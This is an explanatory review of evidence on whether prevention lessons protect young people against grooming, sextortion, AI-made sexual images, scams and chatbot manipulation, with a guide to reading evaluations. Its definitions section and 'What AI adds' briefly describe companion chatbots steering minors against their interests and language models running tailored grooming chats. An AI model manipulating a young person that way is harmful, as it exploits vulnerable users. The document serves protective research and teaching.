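# Does prevention education protect young people against AI-enabled sexual manipulation and fraud?

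## The threats and the lessons meant to prevent them

Prevention education is teaching meant to lower the chance that someone will abuse or defraud a young person, or to limit the harm if it happens. Schools began with lessons about sexual abuse by people around the child. Teachers, police forces and charities added lessons about people who reach children through games and messaging apps as more children got phones. In the past few years, they have added lessons about blackmail with intimate pictures, online scams and images faked with AI. Most of this teaching is for people under 18, though some fraud programmes include university students.

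### The threats

A single case often involves several kinds of harm. The World Health Organization's review *What works to prevent online violence against children?* (2022) describes grooming that leads to blackmail, and blackmail that follows a teenage romance gone bad. Lessons and surveys still mostly treat these threats separately, so it helps to distinguish the terms.

Online grooming is the manipulation of a minor over the internet, usually by an adult, for sexual abuse. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a review of grooming research, divides this gradual process into forming a relationship, working on the child's emotions, testing boundaries and escalating. It notes that the early steps are hard to tell from harmless contact. For example, a man may join a 13-year-old's gaming group, become the one person who listens when she quarrels with her parents, and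 then ask her to keep the friendship secret. He is already grooming her, even though he has not mentioned sex.

Sexual solicitation is a single request for sexual talk, images or acts, which may or may not be part of grooming. A boy who messages a classmate to ask for a nude picture has solicited her, even if he does nothing more.

Sextortion is a threat to publish sexual images, real or fake, unless the victim pays or complies. It is called financial sextortion when the demand is for money. In a typical case, a 16-year-old boy sends a sexual picture to someone he thinks is a girl his own age. Minutes later, that person demands money and threatens to send the picture to his friends.

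A fake sexual image, or sexual deepfake, is a sexual picture or video of a real person that somebody has made or altered with AI. A pupil might turn a classmate's holiday photograph into a nude and share it with the year group, even though she never sent anyone a picture.

In a romance scam, the fraudster pretends to love the victim to get money. For example, a 17-year-old's online girlfriend of two months, whom he has never met, asks him for the fare to visit, then asks for it again a week later. Other scams don't involve romance. A message that seems to come from a games company, for instance, offers a prize in return for a password.

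Manipulation by chatbots is the hardest to define, because there may be no offender. A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. It becomes manipulative when it steers a young person towards something against their interests, whether because a criminal set it up to do so or because of the company's design. For example, a 14-year-old types that she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely, which keeps her up for another hour.

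### How many young people meet them

Most of the survey figures come from two recent sources. *Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), produced for Childlight, a child safety institute at the University of Edinburgh, pooled 103 data sources from 60 countries, all with samples that represent a country or part of one. Its past-year figures come from children and its "before 18" figures from adults looking back. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (Thorn, 2026), from an American non-profit, surveyed 1,003 people aged 9 to 17 in November 2025. Thorn recruited them through their parents from a panel of volunteers, so the results are a useful guide to American children but weaker evidence than a random sample would give.

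| Threat | Worldwide, before age 18 (Stevenson and colleagues) | Worldwide, past year (Stevenson and colleagues) | US, ages 9–17, ever (Thorn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual solicitation | 26.6% | 6.7% | 27% (any online sexual interaction) |
| Sextortion | 9.1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Fake sexual image | no estimate | no estimate | 4% (ages 13–17) |
| Flirty, romantic or sexual talk with a chatbot | no estimate | no estimate | about 7% |

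In a class of thirty, the worldwide solicitation figures come to two children this year and eight by the time they leave school. Stevenson and colleagues' 26.6% includes unwanted sexual messages from other teenagers as well as from adults, and some of the surveys they pooled counted messages that the sender may have sent to many people at once, so it is not the share of children whom an adult has groomed. The 95% confidence interval for the 26.6% is 18.9% to 36.1%. Women were twice as likely as men to recall a solicitation (38.6% against 19%). The past-year figure is well below Childlight's previous one, but Stevenson and colleagues attribute the drop to a new statistical method, so it isn't evidence of progress.

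Survey estimates of online sexual contact with adults vary. WHO cites surveys in which 5% of Americans had experienced online grooming before 18, while 7 to 8% of Spanish adolescents and 22% of German adolescents had had online sexual interactions with adults. Only a tenth of that German group saw the contact as negative, which matters for lesson design because many of the young people being taught will not think of what is happening to them as abuse.

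Thorn's latest survey put the figure for sextortion at 4%, but Thorn's *Sexual Extortion and Young People* (2025) reported 20% among teenage respondents. That study asked 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 about their experiences as minors. Thorn suspects that the respondents' ages and the order of the questions explain part of the gap.

Estimates vary even more for fake sexual images. According to Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens*, more than a third of the 557 American teenagers in a George Mason University survey said that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without their consent. Differences in recruitment and question wording may explain some of the gap between this figure and Thorn's 4%. Neither figure can include victims who do not know that an image exists. Even the lower figure would mean an average of one victim in every class of 25 teenagers.

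Figures on fraud are cruder. WHO cites a 19-country European survey in which 11% of children aged 9 to 16 reported misuse of their personal information, a stolen password or something similar. That tracks hijacked accounts better than money lost to romance scams. The chatbot figure includes conversations that the young person wanted, so it measures exposure rather than manipulation. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* reports that 15% of minors who had had an online sexual interaction confided in a chatbot or asked one for guidance.

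### What the hotlines count

The much larger numbers that newspapers often quote come from hotlines, which count the reports of suspected abuse they receive from companies and the public. These counts miss most victims and may include the same child hundreds of times. WeProtect Global Alliance, the international alliance against online child abuse, warns in its *Global Threat Assessment 2025* (2025) that trends in reporting reflect the capacity to detect and report abuse more than the extent of harm.

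The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where US companies must by law report any child sexual exploitation they become aware of. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the line received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 5,700 of them directly from a victim. Reports of online enticement, which includes grooming and sextortion, rose by 158% to 1.4 million, partly because a 2024 law had required companies to report it. NCMEC also received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI. More than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI and supplied nothing that could identify an offender or a victim. About 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse images.

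Hotline counts are more useful for showing who asks for help, and with what problems. NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from 36,000 the year before, and knows of at least three dozen American boys who have taken their own lives after this crime. In Britain, under-18s can ask for sexual images of themselves to be removed through Report Remove, a service that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs with the helpline Childline. The service received 394 reports of sextortion in 2025, and boys aged 14 to 17 made up 98% of the cases (IWF, *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers*, 2026). Faked pictures featured in 21% of all reports to the service that year (IWF, *Analysis of Report Remove*). In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of suspected fakes, compared with 397 in all of 2025 (IWF, *Hundreds of British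 under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, 2026).

Sextortion victims in surveys differ from those in hotline data. In Thorn's sample, girls and boys reported sextortion equally often, and the most common demand was for more sexual pictures (36%), compared with 16% for money. These percentages are rough because fewer than fifty respondents answered the question about demands. Still, lessons based only on hotline data would prepare boys for a stranger who wants money but offer little to a girl whose former boyfriend has her pictures.

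### What AI adds

AI affects most of these threats. Offenders used to need a child's cooperation to obtain a sexual picture, but now they can make one from an ordinary photograph on a public account, without ever contacting the child. Some of the first offenders that schools have had to deal with are pupils. A language model, an AI system that writes and converses in text, allows one person to run many friendly conversations at the same time and tailor each one to what the child has posted about hobbies, friends or a bad week. WeProtect Global Alliance describes chatbots that impersonate children or adults, and researchers have begun to test how well such AI-run conversations work on people. Cloned voices and faces make a phone or video call weaker proof that a new friend is who he claims to be.

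### What the lessons ask of a young person

School lessons on sexual abuse are the oldest kind of prevention education. Teachers or visiting charity staff give them, mostly to primary and middle-school children, often through stories and role-play. Children learn to recognise a wrong touch or request, refuse, get away and tell an adult. Telling someone about abuse, which professionals call disclosure, takes the most practice. WHO advises that children decide beforehand whom they would tell and practise overcoming the embarrassment.

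Online safety and digital literacy courses apply the same approach to phone use. Australia's online safety regulator and charities such as Childnet in Britain publish such courses. WHO researchers examined 56 of the better-developed programmes from around the world. Almost all covered grooming, 93% covered hacking, fraud and identity theft, and 62% covered sextortion. Among the programmes whose skills content the researchers coded, all encouraged children to seek help and nearly all taught them to refuse or end an uncomfortable exchange. The other instructions varied more, and included keeping personal details private, never meeting an online friend in person and never making a sexual picture of oneself.

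Nearly two-thirds of the programmes presented grooming mainly as a danger from strangers, but in Canadian police data cited by WHO, 61% of offenders in online grooming cases were acquaintances, friends, relatives or partners of the child. More than half warned young people that making a sexual image of themselves could be a crime, which may deter victims of sextortion from coming forward. Only 45% told children that the victim is not to blame, although all the programmes urged them to ask for help.

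Campaigns are shorter than education programmes and reach more people. Police forces, hotlines, charities and technology companies run them through posters, videos and social media, usually asking people to do one thing in a particular situation. For example, NCMEC advises victims of financial sextortion to get help before deciding whether to pay, because paying rarely stops the blackmail, and reminds them that the blackmailer is at fault. It also points them to Take It Down, a free service that turns a picture into a digital fingerprint so that participating platforms can find and remove copies. Even when a campaign fails to prevent the threat, it can do some good if it leads a frightened teenager to tell someone sooner. WHO cautions that public campaigns typically lack the intensity and variety of the education programmes that have succeeded against other problems.

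Prebunking, also called inoculation, means warning people about a manipulation technique and showing them a weakened example before they meet the real thing. Psychologists developed it to counter propaganda and misinformation, and they and some technology companies now deliver it through short videos and games. It aims to teach young people to name the technique, such as false urgency or a demand for secrecy, and to stop and think when they encounter it.

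Parent programmes try to protect children through their parents. Schools and charities give parents guides, conversation prompts and tasks to do with their children, and 88% of the programmes in WHO's sample included some information for parents. Evening meetings at school are a poor way to reach parents, since few come. Children are expected to talk about life online, accept some limits, and go to a parent when something goes wrong.

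All of this teaching assumes that young people who know the advice will follow it when flattered, frightened or in love, and that following it will stop the offender. The second assumption is doubtful where the offender needs only a photograph. Researchers have put comparatively little effort into checking these assumptions. Prevention and awareness accounted for about 17% of the aims that An and colleagues catalogued in social science work on grooming. In 2022 WHO reported good evidence that lessons reduce cyberbullying, but none yet that they reduce online sexual abuse. Courses on hacking and fraud had raised awareness, but no study had tested whether they reduced fraud.

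## How to tell whether a lesson protects anyone

A lesson protects a young person through a series of steps. The pupil learns something, intends to act on it, manages to do so in an exercise, and then does it on a real phone with a real person. If that works, the pupil escapes the abuse or fraud, or gets out of it sooner and with less damage. A programme can succeed at the early steps and fail at the later ones, so a reader of any evaluation should first find out which of these steps the researchers measured.

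*Advancing the Science of Outcome Measurement in Child Sexual Violence Prevention* (Franchino-Olsen, Neelakantan and Silima, 2026) catalogued 362 evaluations of programmes against child sexual violence published since 2000. Nearly half of the programmes taught knowledge and skills to children or young people. The evaluators overwhelmingly measured knowledge, attitudes, beliefs and skills, even where the stated aim was to prevent abuse. An AI tool extracted the data and the reviewers checked only 70 records by hand, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single count.

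### From knowledge to harm

Knowledge is the easiest step to measure. Pupils take a quiz before and after the lesson, and researchers compare their gains with those of pupils who had a different lesson. But the quiz often repeats the lesson. The Children's Knowledge of Abuse Questionnaire, one of the most widely used, tests the ideas that prevention programmes commonly teach. A pupil who has just been taught that boys can be victims too will mark that statement true, but he may still not recognise a blackmailer. Knowledge also fades. *A Preventive Intervention to Reduce Risk of Online Grooming Among Adolescents* (Calvete, Orue and Gámez-Guadix, 2022) reports that pupils' scores rose after a 40-minute lesson on grooming in Spain, then slipped between the three-month and six-month checks. Some of the standard questionnaires are also decades old and predate many of the threats that lessons now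 cover. Evaluators who write their own questions can cover newer threats, but then nobody can compare their results with those of other studies.

To measure intention, researchers ask pupils what they would do if an online friend wanted a picture. Pupils generally know which answer the adults hope for. They also answer calmly, imagining an obvious stranger rather than someone they have come to like. In *Single-exposure messages for child sexual abuse prevention*, Westfal and von Heyden (2026) randomly assigned 2,019 adults in Spain and Portugal to different brief messages, then measured their knowledge, attitudes and intentions. A trial like that can help a campaign choose its wording, but it doesn't show whether any child is safer.

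Testing behaviour comes closer to showing whether a lesson protects pupils, because they have to do something. With young children, researchers often use the "What If" Situations Test, which gauges whether a child can recognise, resist and report inappropriate touching. With teenagers, they might send a harmless imitation of a scam message or stage a practice chat. The results overstate a lesson's benefit when the test scenario closely resembles the one in class, or when pupils guess that they are being tested. Researchers cannot ethically spend weeks winning a 13-year-old's affection to see whether she sends a picture, so tests can imitate a quick trick, such as a fake prize, much better than grooming.

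To measure real-life behaviour, researchers mostly rely on what young people report. The questionnaire in the Spanish trial asks pupils how often an adult has asked them for sexual content and how often they have, for example, talked about sex with an adult online. Pupils who have just learned that this is dangerous have a new reason to hide it, so the lesson can appear to change behaviour when it has only changed what pupils admit. Good questionnaires are also scarce. Of the 218 measures in *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse*, a 2026 review, 13 covered online grooming, and researchers had validated only three of those with high reliability.

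Platform records avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on memory or candour. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* describes a trial, using data from the Japanese company CyberAgent, that randomly assigned warnings and awareness messages to high-risk players. It reports that the messages reduced online risks related to sexual abuse among female users. However, such records cover only one company's service and omit anything said after a conversation moves to another app. Privacy rules also prevented the researchers from publishing the data, which makes the result harder for others to check.

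Victimisation has to be measured separately from behaviour. A girl can do everything the lesson advised and still find a fake sexual image of herself in the class chat, and a boy who replies to a suspicious message may come to no harm. Police and hotline records miss most victims. UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) found that less than 1% of young people's experiences of technology-facilitated sexual exploitation and abuse in those countries reached the authorities. Researchers therefore have to ask young people directly, though many victims do not think of what happened to them as abuse.

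An evaluation's conclusion can depend on how researchers choose and define the outcome, as *Optimizing the Construction of Outcome Measures for Impact Evaluations* shows for trials of programmes against partner violence. If a grooming trial counts every unwanted sexual message, the lesson can hardly succeed, because the sender decides whether to send one. The lesson has a better chance if the trial counts cases in which an adult obtained a picture, because the pupil's response can affect that. Testing many outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. With ten unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% threshold for each, a useless lesson has about a 40% chance of appearing to change at least one.

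Still, counting victims is feasible. Franchino-Olsen and colleagues describe a programme in 130 Tanzanian communities that gave teenagers' families cash alongside other support and reduced the share of girls who experienced sexual violence by five percentage points. Because the families also received money, the result is only weak evidence of what lessons would do on their own.

The last step is harm after a threat arrives. A lesson that stops no blackmailers might still be worthwhile if it leads a boy to tell his sister on the first night instead of after his third payment. Researchers can ask victims how soon they told someone, whether they paid, whether a service removed the pictures and how they were coping months later. But *A systematic review of the perceived barriers to and facilitators* (McGinn, Chereni and McGinnis, 2026) describes disclosure of technology-assisted sexual abuse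 as exceptionally low. Samples would also be small. At the worldwide sextortion rate of 2.5% a year that Stevenson and colleagues estimated, a one-year trial with 1,000 pupils would include about 25 victims.

Comparing all the pupils in each group is also safer than comparing only the victims. If the lesson helps pupils resist the clumsier blackmailers, the victims who remain in that group will be those who met the most determined ones, and they may look worse off than victims who had no lesson. A trial could compare the share of all pupils in each group who both received a threat and kept it secret for a week.

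### What WHO meant by "works"

In 2022 WHO set a demanding standard for saying that a programme works. Researchers must have run several studies comparing children who received it with a similar group who did not, and must have combined the results in a formal synthesis, usually a meta-analysis, which pools them into one estimate. The outcome must be a change in behaviour, such as less victimisation, less offending or more bystanders stepping in. Gains in knowledge, skills, attitudes or confidence are not enough.

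A programme could meet this standard because more bystanders intervened, even with no proof that fewer children became victims. WHO called its conclusions "conditional, contextual, and tentative". Most of the studies came from rich countries, some were decades old, and studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

WHO's positive verdict on cyberaggression, which in practice meant cyberbullying, was based on at least eight reviews, all of which reported benefits and one of which covered 50 studies. Its verdict of "not yet" on online sexual exploitation and abuse, including grooming and sextortion, was based on a single systematic review, in which most of the studies had weak designs. None of those studies measured online behaviour such as sending a sexual image without consent. Two found gains in knowledge, one found no change in attitudes to safety, and one found an unexpected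 increase in risk behaviour.

A lack of evidence does not show that education fails, and WHO still recommended it, based on evidence from related problems. More than 1,100 controlled trials of teaching about drugs, delinquency, sexual risk and similar subjects, with nearly half a million participants, had shown mostly positive but modest effects. The effects of bullying lessons had also carried over to cyberbullying. This reasoning is fairly convincing for image abuse between pupils, since a lesson reaches the likely offenders as well as the likely victims. It is weaker for grooming by adults, because the lesson can only work through what the young person does, and the groomer can adjust his approach when the young person refuses.

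Later reviews have strengthened the case on cyberbullying. Shi, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *School-Based Intervention on Cyberbullying-Related Outcomes*, examined 44 randomised trials from 15 countries and found small but statistically significant reductions in both bullying and victimisation. They found no meaningful change in attitudes, awareness or bystander involvement, which is a reason to doubt that attitude surveys can substitute for counting victims.

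The 2022 conclusion about online sexual exploitation still holds. The *INSPIRE evidence update* (2025), a review of ways to prevent violence against children, drew on 216 systematic reviews from searches that ended in May 2023. It treated online violence as an emerging area whose gaps needed assessment. *A crucial juncture for evidence-based action to end violence against children*, a commentary on the update by Peterman, Njagi and colleagues, lists parenting programmes, whole-school violence prevention, healthy relationships education and cash combined with life skills as proven approaches. None of these is a course on online grooming. A 2026 review of grooming research, *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents*, argues for targeted lessons but cites only the Spanish trial in support. However encouraging that trial is, the standard requires several trials.

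Franchino-Olsen and colleagues point out that cyberbullying research got further partly because its evaluators measured outcomes in ways that let others pool the results. A school or charity planning an evaluation can make its own results easier to pool by using an established questionnaire about behaviour, even if it adds questions of its own.

### How many pupils a trial needs

WHO gave two main reasons for the lack of good evidence on online sexual abuse. Researchers often do not ask about it because the subject is sensitive, and the outcomes are rare, so a study needs many pupils and a long follow-up to record enough cases.

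Suppose that 7% of pupils respond sexually to an adult online during the study, and that a lesson cuts this by a quarter, to 5.25%. Calvete and colleagues recorded rates between 6.4% and 7.2%. Researchers randomly assign pupils to two groups, called arms, and give one arm the lesson and the other a lesson on something else.

They then have to decide how much risk of error they will accept. The usual "5% two-sided" threshold means that, if the lesson did nothing, chance alone would produce a convincing-looking difference, in either direction, one time in twenty. "80% power" means that, if the lesson really does cut the rate by a quarter, the trial will detect this four times out of five. The standard formula gives:

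pupils per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 × 0.93 + 0.0525 × 0.9475) ÷ (0.07 − 0.0525)² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 stands for the 5% threshold and the 0.84 for the 80% power. The middle bracket is the random variation in the two arms. The last bracket is the difference researchers hope to detect. Because the formula squares it, a lesson half as effective would need roughly four times as many pupils. In a trial of this size, with nearly 6,000 pupils, about 205 in the comparison arm and 155 in the lesson arm would have responded to an adult, so the conclusion would depend on a difference of about 50 pupils.

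That calculation treats every pupil as independent of the others. But it is easier to teach whole classes, so researchers often randomise classes instead of pupils. Classmates share friends, apps and teachers, so each extra classmate adds less new information than a pupil from elsewhere. The intraclass correlation measures how alike classmates are, as the share of all the variation in the outcome that lies between classes. At 0, classmates are no more alike than any other pupils, and at 1 their outcomes are identical. With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.02, researchers multiply the sample by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.02, or 1.48. The trial then needs about 4,400 pupils per arm, or around 175 classes. If a fifth of the pupils will probably be missing at the end, it should start with nearly 5,500 per arm.

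Randomising individual pupils requires fewer pupils than randomising whole classes, unless classmates pass on enough of the lesson to each other. In the Spanish trial, researchers randomised pupils within each class, so some of the comparison pupils may have heard about the grooming lesson from classmates. If that gave the comparison arm half of the lesson's benefit, the difference between the arms would halve, and the trial would need about 11,000 pupils per arm instead of 2,900. In this example, randomising whole classes requires fewer pupils once about a fifth of the benefit reaches the comparison arm.

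Most evaluations are far smaller than this. A trial with about 850 pupils would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on this yes-or-no outcome only if the lesson cut the rate by roughly 60%. Researchers can detect smaller effects with the same sample by measuring how often something happened, but a small trial that finds no effect on victimisation is still weak evidence that the lesson doesn't work. If a small trial does find an effect, it has probably overestimated it, because only a large difference would have been statistically significant.

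Pupils who drop out of a trial can also bias its result. Suppose each arm starts with 500 pupils and 50 in each become victims, so the lesson has made no difference. Fifteen victims in the lesson arm skip the final survey because they now recognise what happened and do not want to answer questions about it. The survey will then find 35 victims among 485 pupils, or 7.2%, against 10% in the comparison arm. The lesson will seem to have cut victimisation by more than a quarter.

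### When a good lesson looks harmful

Even a large trial with no drop-out depends on young people recognising what happened to them and being willing to report it. A good lesson should change both. Suppose that true victimisation falls from 10% to 8%, while the share of victims who recognise the abuse and report it to the researchers rises from 50% to 70%. For every 1,000 pupils, the figures are:

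| | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Actual victims | 100 | 80 |
| Victims who recognise and report it | 50 | 56 |
| Measured victimisation | 5% | 5.6% |

In this example, the lesson spares 20 pupils, but the measured rate of victimisation rises. That rate would fall only if fewer than 62.5% of victims reported what happened to them.

A lesson can also appear to protect pupils when it only discourages them from reporting. If it frightens or shames them, true victimisation might stay at 10% while the share of victims who report it falls from 50% to 40%. Measured victimisation would then drop from 5% to 4%, and the school might wrongly conclude that the lesson had worked. Warnings that making a sexual image is a crime, common in the programmes WHO examined, could have this effect.

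Trials of other violence programmes have had the same problem. *Effectiveness of an empowerment-based self-defense program among South African girls* describes a school trial whose interviewers belonged to the organisation that taught the programme and wore its branded clothing, although they did not interview girls they had taught. The programme encouraged girls to speak up, so participants may have felt freer to report violence than girls in the comparison group. The trial also lost some of its clusters, the groups that researchers randomise together, and had less statistical power than planned.

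*Findings from the SASA! Study*, on a community programme against violence towards women in Kampala, also raises the possibility that greater awareness led more women to report violence, which would hide part of the programme's benefit. Reports of sexual violence by partners did not fall in the communities with the programme, but they rose in those without it. A study with no comparison group would have found no benefit on this measure.

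Evaluators can reduce this bias but not remove it. They can ask about events ("Has anyone threatened to share a picture of you?") instead of using labels such as "abuse" or "grooming", which the lesson teaches. They can let pupils answer privately on a screen, with the people who taught the lesson out of the room. They can also show pupils in both trial groups the same short stories and ask which ones describe abuse. If the lesson group recognises many more, a rise in reported victimisation may mean that pupils have learned to name what was already happening.

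### A checklist for reading an evaluation

1. What did the researchers measure: knowledge, intention, behaviour in a test, behaviour in life, victimisation, or harm after a threat? Do the programme's claims go further than that?
2. Was there a comparison group, and did chance decide who was in it?
3. Could the comparison pupils have picked up the lesson from friends? If the researchers randomised classes or schools, did they allow for that in the analysis?
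4. How many pupils experienced the outcome? Thousands of participants may include only a few dozen victims.
5. How long after the lesson did the last measurement take place? A result from the same day says nothing about forgetting.
6. How many pupils dropped out, and did more leave one arm than the other?
7. Did the researchers name their main outcome before they saw the results?
8. Who asked the questions, and might the lesson have made pupils more or less willing to answer honestly?
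9. Did the researchers look for harm, such as more risky behaviour, more fear or less willingness to tell someone?
10. Has another team repeated the result, and has anyone pooled the studies?

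## What school lessons on sexual abuse have achieved

School lessons on sexual abuse have the longest record of any prevention education, so they are the closest guide to what online lessons might achieve. Women's groups working against rape in the United States developed the first programmes in the 1970s. Schools adopted them so quickly that by the mid-1990s an estimated two-thirds of Americans aged 10 to 16 had taken part in one.

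*School-based education programmes for the prevention of child sexual abuse* (Walsh, Zwi and colleagues, 2015) is a systematic review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research. It covers 24 trials, 16 of them in the United States, involving 5,802 pupils altogether. Most trials compared pupils who had taken the lessons with pupils still waiting for them. The programmes used films, plays, puppets and role-play, and 14 of them took less than 90 minutes in total.

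| Outcome | Trials | Pupils | Pooled result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, on a questionnaire | 18 | 4,657 | Effect size 0.61 (0.45 to 0.78) |
| Knowledge, applied to short stories | 11 | 1,688 | Effect size 0.45 (0.24 to 0.65) |
| Protective behaviour in a staged test | 2 | 102 | Odds ratio 5.71 (1.98 to 16.51) |
| Disclosure of abuse | 3 | 1,788 | Odds ratio 3.56 (1.13 to 11.24) |
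| Anxiety or fear | 3 | 795 | Effect size −0.08 (−0.22 to 0.07) |
| Whether less abuse happened | – | – | No adequate data |

Almost all of these pupils were in primary school, except in one trial with adolescents who had intellectual disabilities. No programme ran on a computer or the web. The results are therefore indirect evidence about whether lessons protect teenagers who are targeted through their phones.

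### What children learn

An effect size of 0.61 means that an average pupil who had the lesson would outscore about 73% of those who had not. When children had to say what they would do in a situation described in a short story, the figure was about 67%. Results varied between trials far more than chance would explain, so 0.61 is an average of very different programmes and a poor forecast for any one of them. The gain seems to last. In the four trials that kept an untaught comparison group, the effect was 0.78 soon after the lesson and 0.69 at follow-up, up to six months later.

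Che Yusof, Norhayati and Azman (2022), in *Effectiveness of school-based child sexual abuse intervention among school children*, pooled studies published since 2000 and found a larger effect on knowledge, 0.90. This does not show that lessons have improved, because only eight of the 29 studies were randomised trials, and pupils' gains from before to after the lesson were much smaller in those trials (0.44) than in the other studies (1.43).

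In the Malaysian study *Effectiveness of the SmartShield for knowledge on sexual abuse prevention*, younger primary pupils who watched the programme's videos raised their test scores from 78.5% to 97.1%. Pupils who had not watched them also improved, from 80.1% to 90.3%, perhaps because they took the test three times. Without this comparison group, the researchers would have credited the videos with a gain of nearly 19 points instead of about 8. *The Effects of a Body Safety Training Program for Children* reports better scores on self-protection tests after a programme in a poor region of Türkiye, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the training.

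Teenagers appear to gain less, though few trials have included them. Che Yusof and colleagues found only two secondary-school studies that compared taught and untaught pupils' knowledge. The two studies' combined effect size was 0.28, with an interval from −0.40 to 0.95, which is compatible with a large benefit or none. *Growing up without violence (GWV)* reports a newer, larger trial in Brazil that randomised 60 schools and surveyed pupils aged 12 to 17. It found practically no difference between the two groups in knowledge of the risks of abuse. Weak delivery may partly explain this, but schools that implemented more of the programme did not have significantly better scores.

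### What children do in a staged test

Three of the 24 Cochrane trials tested behaviour directly. Within a day or two of the lesson, a research assistant the child had never met approached them at school and asked for help with a task that meant leaving together, such as fetching something from a car. Children passed if they followed the safety rules and did not go along. They were in kindergarten to third grade, roughly five to nine years old.

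About 79% of the taught children passed, compared with about 39% of the untaught ones, so the pass rate roughly doubled. The odds ratio is higher, at 5.71, because it compares passes divided by failures in each group. The estimate is very imprecise because it depends on only 102 children in two trials. The third and largest trial, with 670 children, did not publish separate pass rates for its two groups. There is no good evidence that the skill lasts. One trial retested only nine of 23 children a month later, and another taught its comparison group the lesson before retesting at six months.

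The review's lead author, Kerryann Walsh, raises a more basic objection in Cochrane's *Teaching children in schools about sexual abuse may help them report abuse* (2015). The tests used unfamiliar actors or research assistants, whereas most abusers are people the child knows. A girl's refusal to walk to a stranger's car doesn't show that she could refuse her swimming coach, who has driven her home all year and now wants her to keep a secret.

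Researchers have an ethical reason not to make the tests more realistic. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, noted in 1996 that a simulated abusive approach might traumatise young children or make them less alert to real danger.

There is some indirect evidence that children use what they learn. Walsh and colleagues cite an American survey of 2,000 young people aged 10 to 16, in which those with more comprehensive prevention education were more likely to use the strategies they had learned when someone threatened or assaulted them. In another study they cite, three-quarters of the sexual offenders questioned said it was effective for a child to say they did not want to take part. Neither study was a trial, and the offenders' answers may be unreliable.

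Later studies have not settled the matter. Che Yusof and colleagues pooled 13 studies of skills and found an effect size of 0.39, less than half that for knowledge. Many of those studies measured skills by what children said they would do. *Young People's Experiences of Attending a Theater-in-Education Program on Child Sexual Exploitation* (May, Kloess and colleagues, 2021) describes a more sceptical meta-analysis, which concluded that even the best programmes are unlikely to change children's behaviour, especially if they are one-off sessions.

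### Whether children tell someone

In the three disclosure trials that Walsh and colleagues pooled, about 14 in every 1,000 children who received the lessons disclosed past or current abuse during or after the programme, compared with 4 in every 1,000 who did not. If the two groups were about the same size, roughly thirteen children who received the lessons and four who did not disclosed abuse.

The trials had ignored the similarity between classmates, which matters with so few cases. When Walsh and colleagues allowed for an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the odds ratio fell from 3.56 to 3.04 and its confidence interval widened to 0.75–12.33. The result was no longer statistically significant, because the interval included 1, which means no difference. The best estimate is still that the lessons roughly triple the odds of disclosure, but they may have no effect or slightly reduce them.

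Other evidence on disclosure is thin. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, a map of the research, lists six randomised trials of school programmes with any outcome related to disclosure, all with at least some risk of bias. Some of the studies on the map asked only what children would do in an imaginary situation. *Implementation of a Universal School-Based Child Sexual Abuse Prevention Program* (Guastaferro, Shipe and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of children in forensic interviews, which found that those who had taken part in a school programme were 82% more likely to disclose. Such interviews take place only after someone has reported or suspected abuse, so the study provides little evidence about children whom nobody is worried about.

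Walsh and colleagues pooled three trials on whether these lessons frighten children, a common worry among parents, and found no sign that they do. The interval in the table is consistent with at most a very small increase in fear. No trial measured whether parents became more anxious.

### Whether less abuse happens

In 1996 the US General Accounting Office examined 16 reviews of programmes that teach children about sexual abuse. The reviews generally agreed that there was no direct evidence that the programmes prevented abuse. Walsh and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2015. Abuse is hard to count, and most trials ended within months.

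The study that people most often cite in favour of prevention, Gibson and Leitenberg's *Child sexual abuse prevention programs* (2000), was retrospective. It surveyed 825 women at a New England university, 62% of whom remembered a "good touch, bad touch" programme at school. Of these women, 8% reported being sexually abused after the programme, while 14% of the women who had never had a programme reported childhood abuse. A later meta-analysis, *Effective Components of School-Based Prevention Programs for Child Abuse*, puts the odds of abuse for women without a programme at 2.11 times those of women with one.

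The survey cannot show that the programmes caused the difference. Girls were not randomly assigned to lessons, and schools that offered them may have served safer neighbourhoods or had more attentive staff. The women also had to remember lessons from a decade or more earlier. In addition, the 8% covers only abuse after the programme. Unless the researchers started counting from a similar age for the other women, the 14% includes abuse in early childhood that the 8% leaves out, which would make the programmes look protective even if they had no effect. The survey is more reassuring about side effects, since women who had taken part in a programme were no less satisfied with their sex lives as adults and did not avoid sex more.

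*Rates of Population-Level Child Sexual Abuse After a Community-Wide Preventive Intervention* (2025) uses official records to compare five Pennsylvania counties that ran a prevention campaign between 2018 and 2020 with matched counties that did not. The campaign combined a school workshop for second-graders, training for about 300 parents in the child welfare system, and training for some 72,000 other adults, backed by advertising. According to University of Rochester's *3 ways to reduce child sexual abuse rates*, substantiated cases fell by 17% relative to the comparison counties and unsubstantiated ones by 34%. The study's lead author, Jennie Noll, says this means 110 fewer abused children.

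The result is encouraging, particularly because lessons that urge children to speak up would tend to increase reports. But the intervals are wide, and at the weak end the fall in substantiated reports would be only a quarter of the central estimate. School closures during the pandemic also cut children off from many of the adults who notice abuse, and may not have affected both sets of counties equally.

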